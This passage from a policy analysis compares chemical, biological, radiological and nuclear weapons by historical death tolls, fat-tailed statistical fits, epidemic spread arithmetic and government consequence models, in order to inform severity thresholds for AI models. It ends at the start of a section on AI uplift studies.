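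The table supports them on this. The chemical attack on Halabja may have killed about 350 times as many people as the one in Tokyo. The biological cases differ far more, from five deaths to about 15 million, but the larger figure comes from a natural pandemic, so it shows what disease can do rather than what attackers have done. The death tolls from the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters are within a factor of three of each other, even though one attack was chemical and the other biological. In these cases, the attacker's resources seem to explain the death toll better than the weapon type does.

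Nuclear weapons are the exception, because both nuclear attacks killed tens of thousands of people. Knowing that a weapon is nuclear therefore gives a fairly good idea of the likely scale of harm, while knowing that it is chemical or biological gives almost none. It is less clear how well the radiological category predicts harm. The Goiânia accident caused few deaths and wide disruption, as expected of a radiological attack, but there have been too few recorded attacks to say much about the worst case.

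### Where chemical weapons don't fit

The attack on Halabja is strong evidence that chemical weapons can do great harm and that the strictest safeguards shouldn't be reserved for nuclear and contagious biological weapons. The attack on Ghouta is too, if the American death count is right. The Bhopal accident shows that a single chemical release can kill thousands of people even when nobody has designed a weapon. But that release was on an industrial scale, and Ackerman and Jacome think that terrorists using the simplest chemicals would need considerable volumes to cause mass destruction.

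Chemical attacks by small groups also look worse when injuries are counted. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) calls chemical attacks the most common form of CBRN terrorism and the most successful in causing casualties. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* examined 779 attacks and found that explosives were used 18 times as often as chemical weapons. Yet the three attacks with the most casualties were all chemical. No other attack in the region killed or injured more than 200 people.

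POICN and its successor also leave out purely criminal attacks. START has begun a separate database of these attacks, which lists 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. They caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries, and most involved chemicals. In another START database, which covers individual perpetrators, Binder found 12 people who each carried out a plot that killed five or more. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Together they killed 203 people, an average of about 17 each, which is slightly more than died in Tokyo.

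If people without advanced training have already killed a dozen or more, a model that helps a novice reach that level may add little to what was already possible. Helping a novice kill hundreds or thousands would be a much bigger change, but a threshold that refers only to "chemical weapons" covers both kinds of help.

### Gaps in the record

The data are uneven. START relies on public sources, so countries with open courts and an active press are probably overrepresented. The United States, for example, accounts for 21% of all events. China reported 24 events in 35 years, and one group carried out 22 of them in 1998. The injury total also looks low. Binder gives at least 5,845 injuries for all 284 attacks, but Tokyo police received more injury reports than that for one attack alone, so the database must use a stricter count for Tokyo. Breiger (2016) raises concerns about the reliability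 of CBRN data, including POICN's, and argues that researchers should tell policymakers when different assumptions about gaps in the data lead to different conclusions.

The largest problem is that the worst events are missing from the record, which better data would not solve. There has been no confirmed deliberate pandemic, and Ackerman and Jacome found no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack by a non-state group using a contagious agent. This absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each of the 28 biological attacks in Binder's data had the same chance *p* of starting a pandemic. The probability of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)²⁸, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 10%. The record alone therefore can't rule out a chance of nearly one in ten per attack. Even this calculation overstates how much the record can rule out, because many of the attacks used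 toxins, which can't spread from person to person and so provide no evidence about contagion.

Such an event would also kill far more people than all the incidents in the database combined. The 546 recorded deaths average about 16 a year. If an attack as deadly as COVID-19 had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add about 1,490 expected deaths a year, more than 90 times as many. Researchers can try to estimate the chance of unprecedented events by fitting curves to the sizes of past ones, but they can't get that estimate by counting incidents by weapon type.

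Nuclear weapons have been used in war twice, both times by the same government in the same war, with early bombs and against a country that could not retaliate in kind. These attacks show what a nuclear explosion does to a city, but they provide almost no evidence about how likely a small group is to obtain a nuclear weapon.

Finally, almost everyone in these databases acted without today's AI tools. Binder concludes that non-state attackers have generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. AI might reduce that shortage. The low death tolls partly reflect it, so they are a poor guide to future deaths if expert advice becomes easy to get. Failed plots may be better evidence. In 12 of the 32 plots that plotters are known to have abandoned, they switched to a conventional plot. AI advice might have kept some of them working on the original weapon, though the result would not necessarily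 have been deadlier, since conventional attacks can also kill thousands.

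## What statistics say about the largest events

Researchers usually estimate the chance of an event larger than any on record by fitting a curve to the sizes of past events and extending it. Hydrologists do this for floods and insurers for natural disasters. Since the mid-2000s a few researchers have done the same for terrorist attacks and epidemics. The curves also show how much of the total harm comes from the largest events, which matters for deciding where to set a threshold.

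### Fat tails and power laws

City populations vary far more than adult heights, which cluster around an average. No adult is ten times as tall as another. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) point out in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that the 600 largest US cities averaged about 166,000 people in the 2000 census, while New York had 8 million. If heights varied the way city populations do, about 10,000 Americans would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

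City sizes have a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large cases account for a large share of the total. The simplest fat-tailed curve is the power law. For events above a minimum size *m*, the probability that an event is larger than *x* is

P(X > *x*) = (*x*/*m*)^−(*a* − 1)

The exponent *a* sets how quickly large events become rare, so a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. Events ten times the size are about 25 times rarer when *a* = 2.4, but only about 13 times rarer when *a* = 2.1.

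To get from events to deaths, each event has to count in proportion to its size. The frequency of events of size *x* falls as *x*^−*a*, so the deaths they cause fall more slowly, as *x*^−(*a* − 1). Adding up those deaths from some size *t* upward, and dividing by the same sum from *m* upward, gives a simple result when *a* is greater than 2:

share of deaths from events larger than *t* = (*t*/*m*)^−(*a* − 2)

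With *a* = 2.4, events more than 100 times the minimum size make up about 0.16% of events (100^−1.4) but 16% of deaths (100^−0.4). With *a* = 2.1, they make up about 0.6% of events and 63% of deaths. Lowering the exponent by 0.3, a difference that is hard to detect in a small dataset, therefore raises their share of deaths from about a sixth to nearly two-thirds.

When *a* is 2 or less, the formula for the share does not work because the mean is infinite. If events are grouped into bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000, and so on, each band contributes 10^(2 − *a*) times as many deaths as the band below it. With *a* = 2.4 that is about 40%, so the contributions shrink and the total stays finite. With *a* = 2 every band contributes the same amount, and with a lower *a* each band contributes more than the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

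If a curve fitted to death tolls has an infinite mean, the mean of the recorded events is still finite, but it keeps rising as data accumulate because a much bigger event eventually occurs. Death tolls can't exceed the number of people alive, so analysts impose a maximum. This makes the curve's mean finite, but its value depends heavily on that maximum.

### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and colleagues used a database of terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006, of which 9,101 killed someone. Those attacks killed about four people on average, and the largest, in New York on September 11, killed 2,749. For the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, the researchers estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood, which selects the value that makes the observed tolls most probable, and found *a* = 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. They concluded that the September 11 attacks fitted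 the same pattern as smaller attacks and needed no separate explanation.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked how likely an attack as deadly as the one in New York, which killed 2,749 people, had been. They removed that attack from a set of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and resampled the rest 10,000 times. Each time, they refitted the curve and calculated the chance of at least one attack that killed 2,749 people or more.

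The first formula above is enough for a rough estimate. The exponent was 2.4 for attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the chance that any one of these killed 2,749 or more was (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about one in 2,600. There were 994 such attacks, which gives a 32% chance of at least one that large. The full method gave 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 41%. When the researchers also let the starting point of the tail vary, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18% to 67%.

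Clauset and Woodard also tried two other curves. A stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than a power law, gave 19%. A log-normal, which looks like a bell curve when sizes are on a logarithmic scale, gave 11%. They could not tell from the data which of the three curves was right, so they report a range of 11% to 35%.

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) offers a possible explanation for the power law. In its model, terrorist cells merge and break up over time, which produces an exponent of 2.5, close to the observed value. This gives mild support for extending the curve. But many processes generate power laws, and Clauset and Woodard still consider the mechanism unclear.

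### Epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics that killed about 200,000 people or more. The curve corresponds to *a* = 1.62, which implies an infinite mean unless something caps the toll. After capping it at the world's population, they estimated a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics of this size, compared with 13.9 million in the data.

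The exponent *a* is highly uncertain. Within one standard error it lies between about 1.5 and 1.9, and within two it can exceed 2, which would make the mean finite. Cirillo and Taleb also varied each death toll at random by up to 20% and, separately, dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. The exponent stayed below 2 in both tests. However, 20% is a small variation, since their own sources put the Plague of Justinian anywhere between 25 million and 100 million deaths.

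Their list shows how uneven the tolls are, even without a fitted curve. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS account for about 82% of the deaths on it. The 47 epidemics below the 200,000 cut-off, almost two-thirds of the list, account for about 0.6%. That group includes COVID-19, which had killed only about 133,500 people when the authors compiled the data. Moving it above the cut-off would slightly sharpen the contrast.

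In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues instead measured intensity, or deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had usable death counts, and found a tail exponent equivalent to *a* = 1.71. They estimate that, at the recent rate of new epidemics, one as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about every 879 years and one as intense as COVID-19 about every 129 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) introduced these figures, replacing the original 400 and 59 years, but did not change the exponent.

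The forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) counts epidemic deaths by year rather than by epidemic. Measured as a share of the world's population, 94% of these deaths fell in years when epidemics killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Grilo's table places about half of the deaths in 14 of the 524 years.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) notes that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a fat one. Suppose the probability that the growth rate exceeds *r* is e^(−λ*r*), where λ is a constant, so very fast growth is exponentially rare. If the toll after time *T* is e^(*rT*), the probability that the toll exceeds *x* is *x*^(−λ/*T*), which is a power law. The tail is fat because small differences in growth compound into large differences in deaths. This argument doesn't apply to toxic chemicals, because they don't reproduce.

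The studies define the exponent in different ways, so the table converts each estimate to *a*.

| Study | Data behind the estimate | Start of tail | Exponent *a* | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and colleagues | 547 terrorist attacks | 12 deaths | 2.38 | ± 0.06 |
| Clauset and Woodard | 994 terrorist attacks | 10 deaths | 2.4 | ± 0.1 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 25 epidemics | About 200,000 deaths | 1.62 | About 1.5 to 1.9 (one standard error) |
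| Marani and colleagues | 182 epidemics with death counts | 0.03 deaths per 1,000 people per year | 1.71 | Robust to changes of up to 50% in each intensity |

### How far to trust the curves

Even the larger datasets contain very few extreme events. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, refitted Cirillo and Taleb's data and found that a log-normal described all 72 epidemics well. A power law was the preferred fit only for the 21 largest, and data that Corral simulated from a log-normal showed the same pattern. The terrorism studies had a similar problem. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, but Clauset and Woodard could not reject it when they compared only the tails.

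Some statisticians reserve "fat-tailed" for curves that approach a power law, a definition that excludes the log-normal. The distinction matters less for setting thresholds than it might seem. Corral used the log-normal to calculate that an epidemic that had already killed a million people would kill about 109 million on average by its end. Corral considers that figure exaggerated, and the historical average for such epidemics is about 21 million. On either figure, most of the deaths come from the largest epidemics.

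The choice of cut-off, the size at which the tail begins, is a bigger problem. In Corral's power-law fits, *a* rises from 1.34 with a cut-off of 33,000 deaths to 1.45 at about 360,000, and passes 2 at the highest cut-offs, where very few epidemics remain. Clauset and Woodard found similar instability when they switched to the Global Terrorism Database, where the best fit was *a* = 2.91 for attacks with at least 39 deaths. With that exponent, events over 100 times the minimum would cause only 1.5% of deaths instead of 16%. Yet the estimated chance of an attack on the scale of September 11 rose to 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%, partly because that database contains almost three times as many deadly attacks.

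Gaps in historical records also make the tail look heavier than it is. Cirillo and Taleb's list has only one epidemic between the 730s and 1485, the Black Death, but eleven since 2008, and nobody thinks epidemics were that rare in the Middle Ages. Corral names ten epidemics in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people and are missing from the list. Chroniclers were more likely to record a catastrophe than a local outbreak, and dropping epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for that.

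Extrapolating from past events assumes that whatever produced them will continue. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives a counterexample. A forecast made in 1864 from history alone would have predicted no killings of US presidents in office over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three. It also notes that terrorist attacks cluster, because one attack raises the chance of another, whereas Clauset and Woodard treated attacks as independent.

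The number of deadly attacks per year is also unstable. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard's forecasts of the chance of another attack that large between 2012 and 2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve they used and whether they assumed 400 or 10,000 deadly attacks a year. For epidemics, Marani and colleagues left out those that vaccines or treatments had ended and all those after 1945, so their curve describes disease without much of modern medicine.

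AI could change the risk of very large attacks in two ways. If it only made attacks more frequent, the distribution of attack sizes would keep its shape, and the chance of a very large attack would rise with the number of attacks. If it gave small groups skills they had lacked, the tail of the distribution could become fatter, and data from before the change would not show it.

The cap on deaths causes another problem when *a* is below 2. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, kept Cirillo and Taleb's exponent and changed only how the curve ends near the world's population. Depending on the ending, the average toll for epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 30 million. Cirillo and Taleb's own method concentrates probability near the death of everyone on Earth, which Corral calls unphysical. Historical data can't show which ending is right, because the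 curves diverge well beyond the largest recorded epidemic, which killed about 140 million people.

Finally, one curve may combine several different processes. Clauset and colleagues split the attacks by location and fitted total casualties (deaths plus injuries). The exponent was 2.02 in industrialized countries and 2.51 elsewhere. Events over 100 times the minimum would account for about 91% of casualties in the first group and 10% in the second, a difference that a single worldwide exponent hides. The exponent also varied by weapon type, from 1.5 for chemical or biological weapons, based on very few attacks, to 2.6 for knives. For epidemics, mixing diseases can't be the only source of the heavy tail. Campolieti (2021), in *Tail risks and infectious disease*, found that deaths from influenza alone in the US were heavy-tailed from 1900 to 2018.

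### Too few CBRN attacks to fit

Ideally, researchers would fit a separate curve to each weapon type, but there are too few data to do this reliably. Of the 10,878 attacks Clauset and colleagues had, only 19 were chemical or biological attacks that killed or injured anyone. They estimated *a* = 1.5 for casualties from these attacks, with a standard error of 0.2, which would imply an infinite mean. But the database recorded about 5,200 casualties from the 19 attacks, and 5,012 of those were from the Tokyo subway attack. The other 18 attacks averaged 11 casualties each. The researchers warned that the data were sparse and that the Tokyo figure was too high.

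The larger START dataset has 65 attacks known to have been deadly, which is still too few to solve the problem. The standard error of a fitted exponent is roughly (*a* − 1)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of events in the tail. Even if one power law with *a* = 2.4 covered all 65 attacks, the standard error would be about 0.17, and a range of two standard errors either way would run from 2.05 to 2.75. The share of deaths from events over 100 times the minimum could then be anywhere from about 3% to 78%.

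Splitting those 65 attacks by type would make the estimates worse, and a curve for biological attacks would still have to combine releases of contagious agents with poisonings, which harm only the people exposed. Pooling all the types gives a bigger sample, but the result mostly describes chemical attacks.

Clauset and Woodard estimated the probability that each type of weapon would produce an attack as deadly as September 11 during the four decades they studied. Their estimates were 2.3% for chemical and biological weapons together, with an interval of 0% to 8.5%, and 37% for explosives. They attribute the low figure to the rarity of chemical and biological attacks, which outweighed the fatter tail in their death tolls. The estimates are useful as history, but an AI developer can't use them to rank the weapon types, because AI might change how rare chemical and biological attacks are.

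### Harm floors and averages

With the terrorism exponent of 2.4 and a minimum of 10 deaths per attack, a harm floor of 100 deaths would cover about 4% of attacks and 40% of deaths. Raising the floor to 1,000 would cover only about 0.16% of attacks and 16% of deaths. The attacks that the higher floor leaves out are individually smaller but together cause about 24% of deaths, so ignoring them would be a mistake in a policy meant to reduce all deaths from terrorism.

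For epidemics, a high floor excludes few of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb's data cover 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, and the 18 that killed a million or more account for more than 98% of the deaths. A deliberate epidemic might not follow the historical pattern, but it would spread by the same compounding growth, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that deaths would be similarly concentrated.

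The difference in the tails is evidence for treating pandemic-class harm separately, but not for treating the whole biological category separately. The difference comes from contagion, and many biological agents, including anthrax, don't normally spread from person to person. The difference also means that, if the possible events include a pandemic, most of the effort under a framework with one low floor for every weapon type could go to events that contribute little to expected deaths.

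Average past casualties are an even worse basis for a threshold. The 284 CBRN attacks in START's data killed an average of about two people each, which would make the whole category look minor. One more attack that killed a million people would raise that average to about 3,500.

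## What models say each weapon type could do

Where there are too few past attacks to fit a curve, governments and researchers can try to calculate the harm an attack might do. A consequence model starts from a specified attack, estimates how many people it would reach, and calculates the deaths, illness and cost. Many of these models leave out how likely the attack is, but they can still show whether weapon types differ in the most harm they could do.

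### How contagion changes the arithmetic

Toxic chemicals and scattered radioactive material harm the people they reach. If the share of exposed people who die stays the same, deaths rise roughly in proportion to the number exposed. The same is true of a disease agent that doesn't spread between people. It multiplies inside each victim, but the number of victims stops growing when the exposure ends.

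A contagious agent multiplies the number of victims too. Epidemiologists measure this with the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people each case infects. Suppose 100 people catch a disease with an *R* of 0.9. They infect 90 others, who infect 81, and so on, so the total is

100 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

The outbreak reaches ten times the size of the first group, but each round of infection is smaller than the last and the disease dies out.

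When *R* is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the last, at least at first. With an *R* of 2, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round and about a million in the twentieth. Growth slows only as fewer people are left to infect.

A short argument gives the eventual total. Let *z* be the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end. If each infected person has *R* infectious contacts, spread at random over the population, the average person receives *Rz* of them during the epidemic. The chance of receiving none is then e^(−*Rz*), and the people who receive none are the ones who escape. The share infected is therefore

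*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

With an *R* of 2, the solution is about 0.8, so the disease infects about 80% of a population with no immunity and no countermeasures. The table applies the same calculation to a city of one million people, adjusted slightly for the size of the first group.

| People each case infects (*R*) | Total infected if 100 people catch it first | Total infected if 1,000 people catch it first |
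|---|---|---|
| 0 (not contagious) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| 1.1 | About 177,000 | About 184,000 |
| 2 | About 797,000 | About 797,000 |

Making the first group infected ten times as large leads to ten times as many infections in the first two rows, but makes almost no difference in the last two. For a disease that kept spreading, the attacker's resources would therefore matter much less than they seem to have in past attacks. Chance matters more when the first group is very small. With an *R* of 2 and random contacts, a single case fails to start an epidemic about 20% of the time. With real diseases, this probably happens more often, because a few people tend to cause most of the infections and many infect nobody.

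*R* depends on more than the disease itself, and immunity, behavior and medicine can all change the outcome. If 40% of people are already immune to a disease with an *R* of 2, the same reasoning gives a total of about 19% of the population infected instead of 80%. If half are immune, each case infects one other person on average and no large epidemic follows. Staying at home or isolating when ill has a similar effect, since cutting infectious contacts by 55% lowers an *R* of 2 to 0.9. But infections can rise again if people return to normal before enough are immune. Vaccines can reduce spread, deaths or both, while a treatment may save lives without slowing the spread.

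The estimate can also be too low, because the formula assumes that nobody catches the disease twice. It is best used as a rough guide to an unchecked epidemic, rather than a forecast for a society that tries to contain the disease.

### Estimates for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the congressional report whose large death tolls Enemark distrusts, contains the best-known public comparison. The office estimated the area where a single attack would kill most unprotected people, then multiplied it by a city's population density. The ranges below for chemical and biological weapons cover three weather scenarios.

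| Weapon | Estimated deaths from one attack |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 300 to 8,000 |
| Biological, not contagious | 130,000 to 3 million |
| Nuclear, Hiroshima-size bomb | 23,000 to 80,000 |
| Nuclear, hydrogen bomb | 570,000 to 1.9 million |

These ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty. The nuclear ranges reflect only the assumed population density, which runs from 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometer. Changing the weather multiplied the chemical estimates by about ten and the biological estimates by about seven. Seeing only one scenario can therefore be misleading. Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reprints the scenario in which a chemical attack kills 400 to 800 people, but the office's highest estimate for a chemical attack was ten times that.

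The estimates also assume an efficient attack on people with no protection. The Office of Technology Assessment expected chemical weapons to kill fewer well-protected people than ordinary explosives would. Chemical and biological attacks by small groups have also fallen far short of these figures. The table therefore shows what a capable attacker might do under favorable assumptions rather than what a typical attacker would achieve.

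Only the nuclear figures can be checked against history. The lower estimates of deaths in 1945 imply about 70,000 at Hiroshima, near the top of the office's range for a bomb of that size. The higher estimates would probably put Hiroshima above that range. Estimates for a modern terrorist attack are similar in scale. According to a summary by OODA Loop, a security analysis site, RAND estimated that a nuclear explosion at the Port of Long Beach in California could kill 60,000 people immediately, expose 150,000 more to hazardous radiation and cause ten times the economic loss of September 11.

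Whether nuclear or biological weapons rank as more dangerous depends on how they are compared. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that biological weapons could, in principle, kill more people for their weight, but that nuclear weapons remained the most destructive because they also destroy property on a massive scale. Its highest estimate of deaths from a biological attack is more than 35 times its highest estimate for a Hiroshima-size bomb, even though the biological estimate assumes no contagion.

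The office left contagion out because the agents that militaries usually considered don't spread from person to person. A government that used a contagious disease would risk infecting its own population or neutral countries, and the disease might spread too slowly to affect a battle. The office added that a clandestine terrorist might not care about these problems. So the best-known comparison of weapon types excludes a contagious outbreak, the biological event with the largest potential death toll, for reasons that apply mainly to governments.

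There is no similar published range for a deliberate pandemic. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) quotes an expert committee's warning that such a pandemic could cause millions of casualties, far more than the committee expected from nuclear terrorism. "Casualties" usually includes people who fall ill and recover, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the deaths in the table. It is also a judgement rather than a calculation, although simple arithmetic makes it plausible. A disease that infected 80% of a country of 100 million people and killed 1% of those infected would cause 800,000 deaths there, and it would also spread to other countries.

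### Radiological weapons and mass disruption

The 1993 comparison does not include a radiological weapon. Later studies of dirty bombs mostly predict few deaths from radiation and very large costs. *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, by Levi and Kelly (2002), physicists at the Federation of American Scientists, describes a hypothetical attack in which most injuries come from traffic accidents as people flee. Radioactive dust settles over nearly 60 city blocks, residents refuse to return after the cleanup, and the total cost is tens of billions of dollars.

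The gap between deaths and costs comes largely from strict contamination rules. Levi and Kelly report that the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended abandoning an area if cleanup couldn't bring the added risk of dying from cancer down to about one in 10,000. If 100,000 people lived in an area exactly at that limit, about ten would eventually die of the added cancers. If the contamination were slightly worse and cleanup didn't work, all 100,000 would have to leave, so the cost would depend on the whole population even though only a very small fraction would have died.

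So part of the damage depends on which radiation limit the government applies. Levi and Kelly simulated more than 100 releases. In their Manhattan example, about 800 square kilometers exceeded the strict federal guideline, but only about 15 exceeded the level at which an international radiation commission recommends relocation. A government could greatly shrink the affected area by accepting a higher risk of cancer, and Levi and Kelly think it might have to.

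The low death toll also depends on people leaving. In the same example, residents of about 20 city blocks would face a one-in-ten added risk of dying from cancer if they stayed for 30 years without any cleanup. Evacuation and cleanup prevent most of those deaths, and much of the financial cost comes from preventing them.

People also avoid places that officials have declared safe. For Decision Research's *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, researchers asked a nationwide panel about an imaginary dirty bomb and an imaginary earthquake in the city, with the affected areas declared safe after 30 days. The dirty bomb made people much more reluctant to visit the city or do business there than the earthquake did. CREATE, a research center at the University of Southern California, describes an economic model that included such reactions and estimated that an attack on the city's financial district would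 cost nearly $16 billion over a decade, mostly because of psychological effects. Survey answers may overstate what people would do, but the accident at Goiânia, which killed four people, also damaged the local economy.

At ports, the loss comes from stopping trade. In *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks*, Rosoff and Von Winterfeldt (2007) narrowed 36 scenarios for attacks on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach to the two they judged most plausible. Even a major release would cause only tens or at most hundreds of cancers, which would appear years later. Closing the harbors could cost tens of billions of dollars, including decontamination, depending on how long the ports stay closed and how well shippers adapt. PPIC, a Californian policy institute, has published an analysis concluding that earlier port shutdowns had no great effect on the economy. Those shutdowns didn't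 involve radioactive contamination, so they may understate the cost of a dirty bomb attack.

An evacuation can itself kill people. *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two studies of dirty bombs by Sandia National Laboratories. Neither study predicted any immediate deaths from radiation, but a large bomb could cause about $30 billion in damage and 1,500 deaths during the evacuation, and a considerably smaller one could cause $24 billion and 800 deaths. On the higher estimate, the attack would pass the British floor of 1,000 deaths for a catastrophe even though radiation had killed no one by then. It would be a mass-disruption event and, on some definitions, also a mass-casualty one.

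US agencies disagree about which of these harms should count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets security rules for radioactive material based on the prompt deaths and direct health effects it could cause. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) contrasts this with two other agencies, which give the most weight to economic and social damage and so protect some material that the commission's stricter rules don't cover. GAO wants the commission to also count evacuation deaths and economic damage. In *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit*, the commission's staff called GAO's assumptions about the consequences faulty and said GAO had ignored the government's ability to limit the damage. By April 2025 the commission still hadn't accepted the recommendation.

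The agencies have similar views of the threat and all place dirty bombs in the same weapon category, but they reach different conclusions about which material needs protection because they measure harm differently. A developer that adopted a severity threshold for AI models would also have to choose how to measure harm. If it counted only deaths, it could reasonably exclude most radiological attacks.

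### The US government's combined assessments

The US Department of Homeland Security has tried to compare all four types directly. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) describes a series of terrorism risk assessments, beginning with a biological one in 2006. Chemical assessments followed, along with integrated ones in 2008 and 2011 that covered all four types. Each assessment combines the likelihood of an attack with its consequences, using software that runs millions of hypothetical scenarios. The results are classified, so nobody outside government can check how the types rank.

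DHS also produces narrower studies, called material threat assessments, which estimate how many people a plausible, severe attack would expose. The health department then calculates how many of those people would fall ill or die. Health officials objected when GAO called these "risk assessments", because the studies don't estimate the probability of an attack. An AI developer could use such studies only for the severity half of a risk threshold.

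*The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (DHS, 2011) compared terrorist attacks with natural disasters and accidents. DHS set a minimum level of harm for many of these events. For example, an earthquake had to cause more than $100 million in direct losses, and a bombing had to kill or injure at least one person. DHS counted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by weapon type alone, with no minimum, reasoning that they could have a national psychological impact even with few casualties.

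DHS reported six kinds of harm separately, including deaths, direct economic costs and psychological distress. It considered a single measure infeasible and didn't convert deaths into money. It compared events only to within a factor of ten, which is probably about as precise as the evidence allows. The approach works for planners who can weigh several kinds of harm at once, but a threshold requires a yes-or-no answer.

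The 2006 biological assessment has drawn the most detailed public criticism. It ranked 28 disease agents. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, and the software multiplied these probabilities and combined the result with the estimated consequences. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data behind them.

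Parnell and colleagues, who were members of the committee, object that this treats terrorists like earthquakes. Someone using the method before September 11 would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and weapon, and multiplying these by the deaths would have made the attack look insignificant. This argument is incomplete, because any exact sequence of events is unlikely and a proper assessment adds up the risk from all the sequences. If each of five steps has a one in ten chance, one sequence has a probability of one in 100,000, but a thousand such sequences together have a probability of about one in 100.

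However, they were right that attackers look for weaknesses and change their plans when defenses improve, which makes the probabilities depend on the decisions that the assessment is supposed to inform. The committee proposed using models to calculate an attacker's best option instead of asking experts to guess it. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) likewise concluded that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is inadequate for terrorism, where the three aren't independent.

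The committee's complaint about precision matters more for comparing weapon types. The 2006 models of contagious disease needed inputs for which there were no data. Parnell and colleagues say the clinical and epidemiological evidence couldn't support that level of detail for any agent on the list. In the city of one million described earlier, raising *R* from 0.9 to 1.1 increased the total from 1,000 infections to about 177,000. If researchers can't estimate *R* that closely for an agent nobody has ever released, a single predicted death toll means very little. A model of a chemical release is also uncertain, but a 20% error in the number of people exposed changes the predicted deaths by about 20%.

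The committee advised DHS not to extend the method to the other weapon types until it was improved. DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to incorporate credible criticisms, and issued its second integrated assessment in 2011. It isn't clear how much the work affected decisions. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments, which had directly informed only two of its 12 response plans for such attacks. For two of the other plans, officials hadn't known the assessments existed.

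### Maximum harm by weapon type

The models support grouping by weapon type more than the record of attacks does. For a single attack, published estimates reach thousands of deaths for chemical weapons and tens of thousands for a small nuclear bomb. For radiological weapons, they reach hundreds of cancers or, if evacuation deaths are counted, somewhat more than a thousand deaths. A developer with no other information could reasonably treat help with a nuclear weapon as more serious than help with a dirty bomb.

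"Biological" is the category that groups agents with different limits on harm. If an agent isn't contagious, the number of people exposed sets the limit, as it does for a chemical. That limit can still be very high, since the 1993 estimates reach 3 million deaths. With contagion and an *R* above 1, the limit depends on the size of the population, the disease and the response, and hardly at all on how many people the attacker reached. A contagious agent whose *R* stays below 1 belongs with the non-contagious agents here, because its total harm remains proportional to the initial exposure. Whether an agent is contagious is therefore a useful first test, but whether it would keep spreading once people responded is a more exact one.

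The harm bands also group together attacks with very different death tolls. A chemical attack that killed 1,000 people and a non-contagious biological attack that killed 3 million would both count as mass-casualty events, although the second is 3,000 times as deadly. Separating contagious agents from the rest solves only part of the problem, so a developer that set its triggers by harm would still need numerical thresholds within the mass-casualty band.

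Contagion also affects how much harm an AI model's help could add. If a model helped someone expose twice as many people to a chemical, expected deaths would roughly double. For a disease that can sustain its own spread, most of the harm depends on whether the outbreak starts at all. A modest increase in a person's chance of success could therefore add far more expected deaths than the same increase would for a weapon that harms only the people it directly reaches.

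## What uplift tests measure, and why they are organized by weapon type

An uplift test compares people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Most published tests cover only biology, and their designs differ too much for anyone to rank weapon types by comparing studies. The main exception is a study in which Amazon researchers tested all four weapon types with similar procedures. They found the clearest uplift for radiological weapons, which have the lowest predicted death toll of the four in consequence models.

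### One study of all four types

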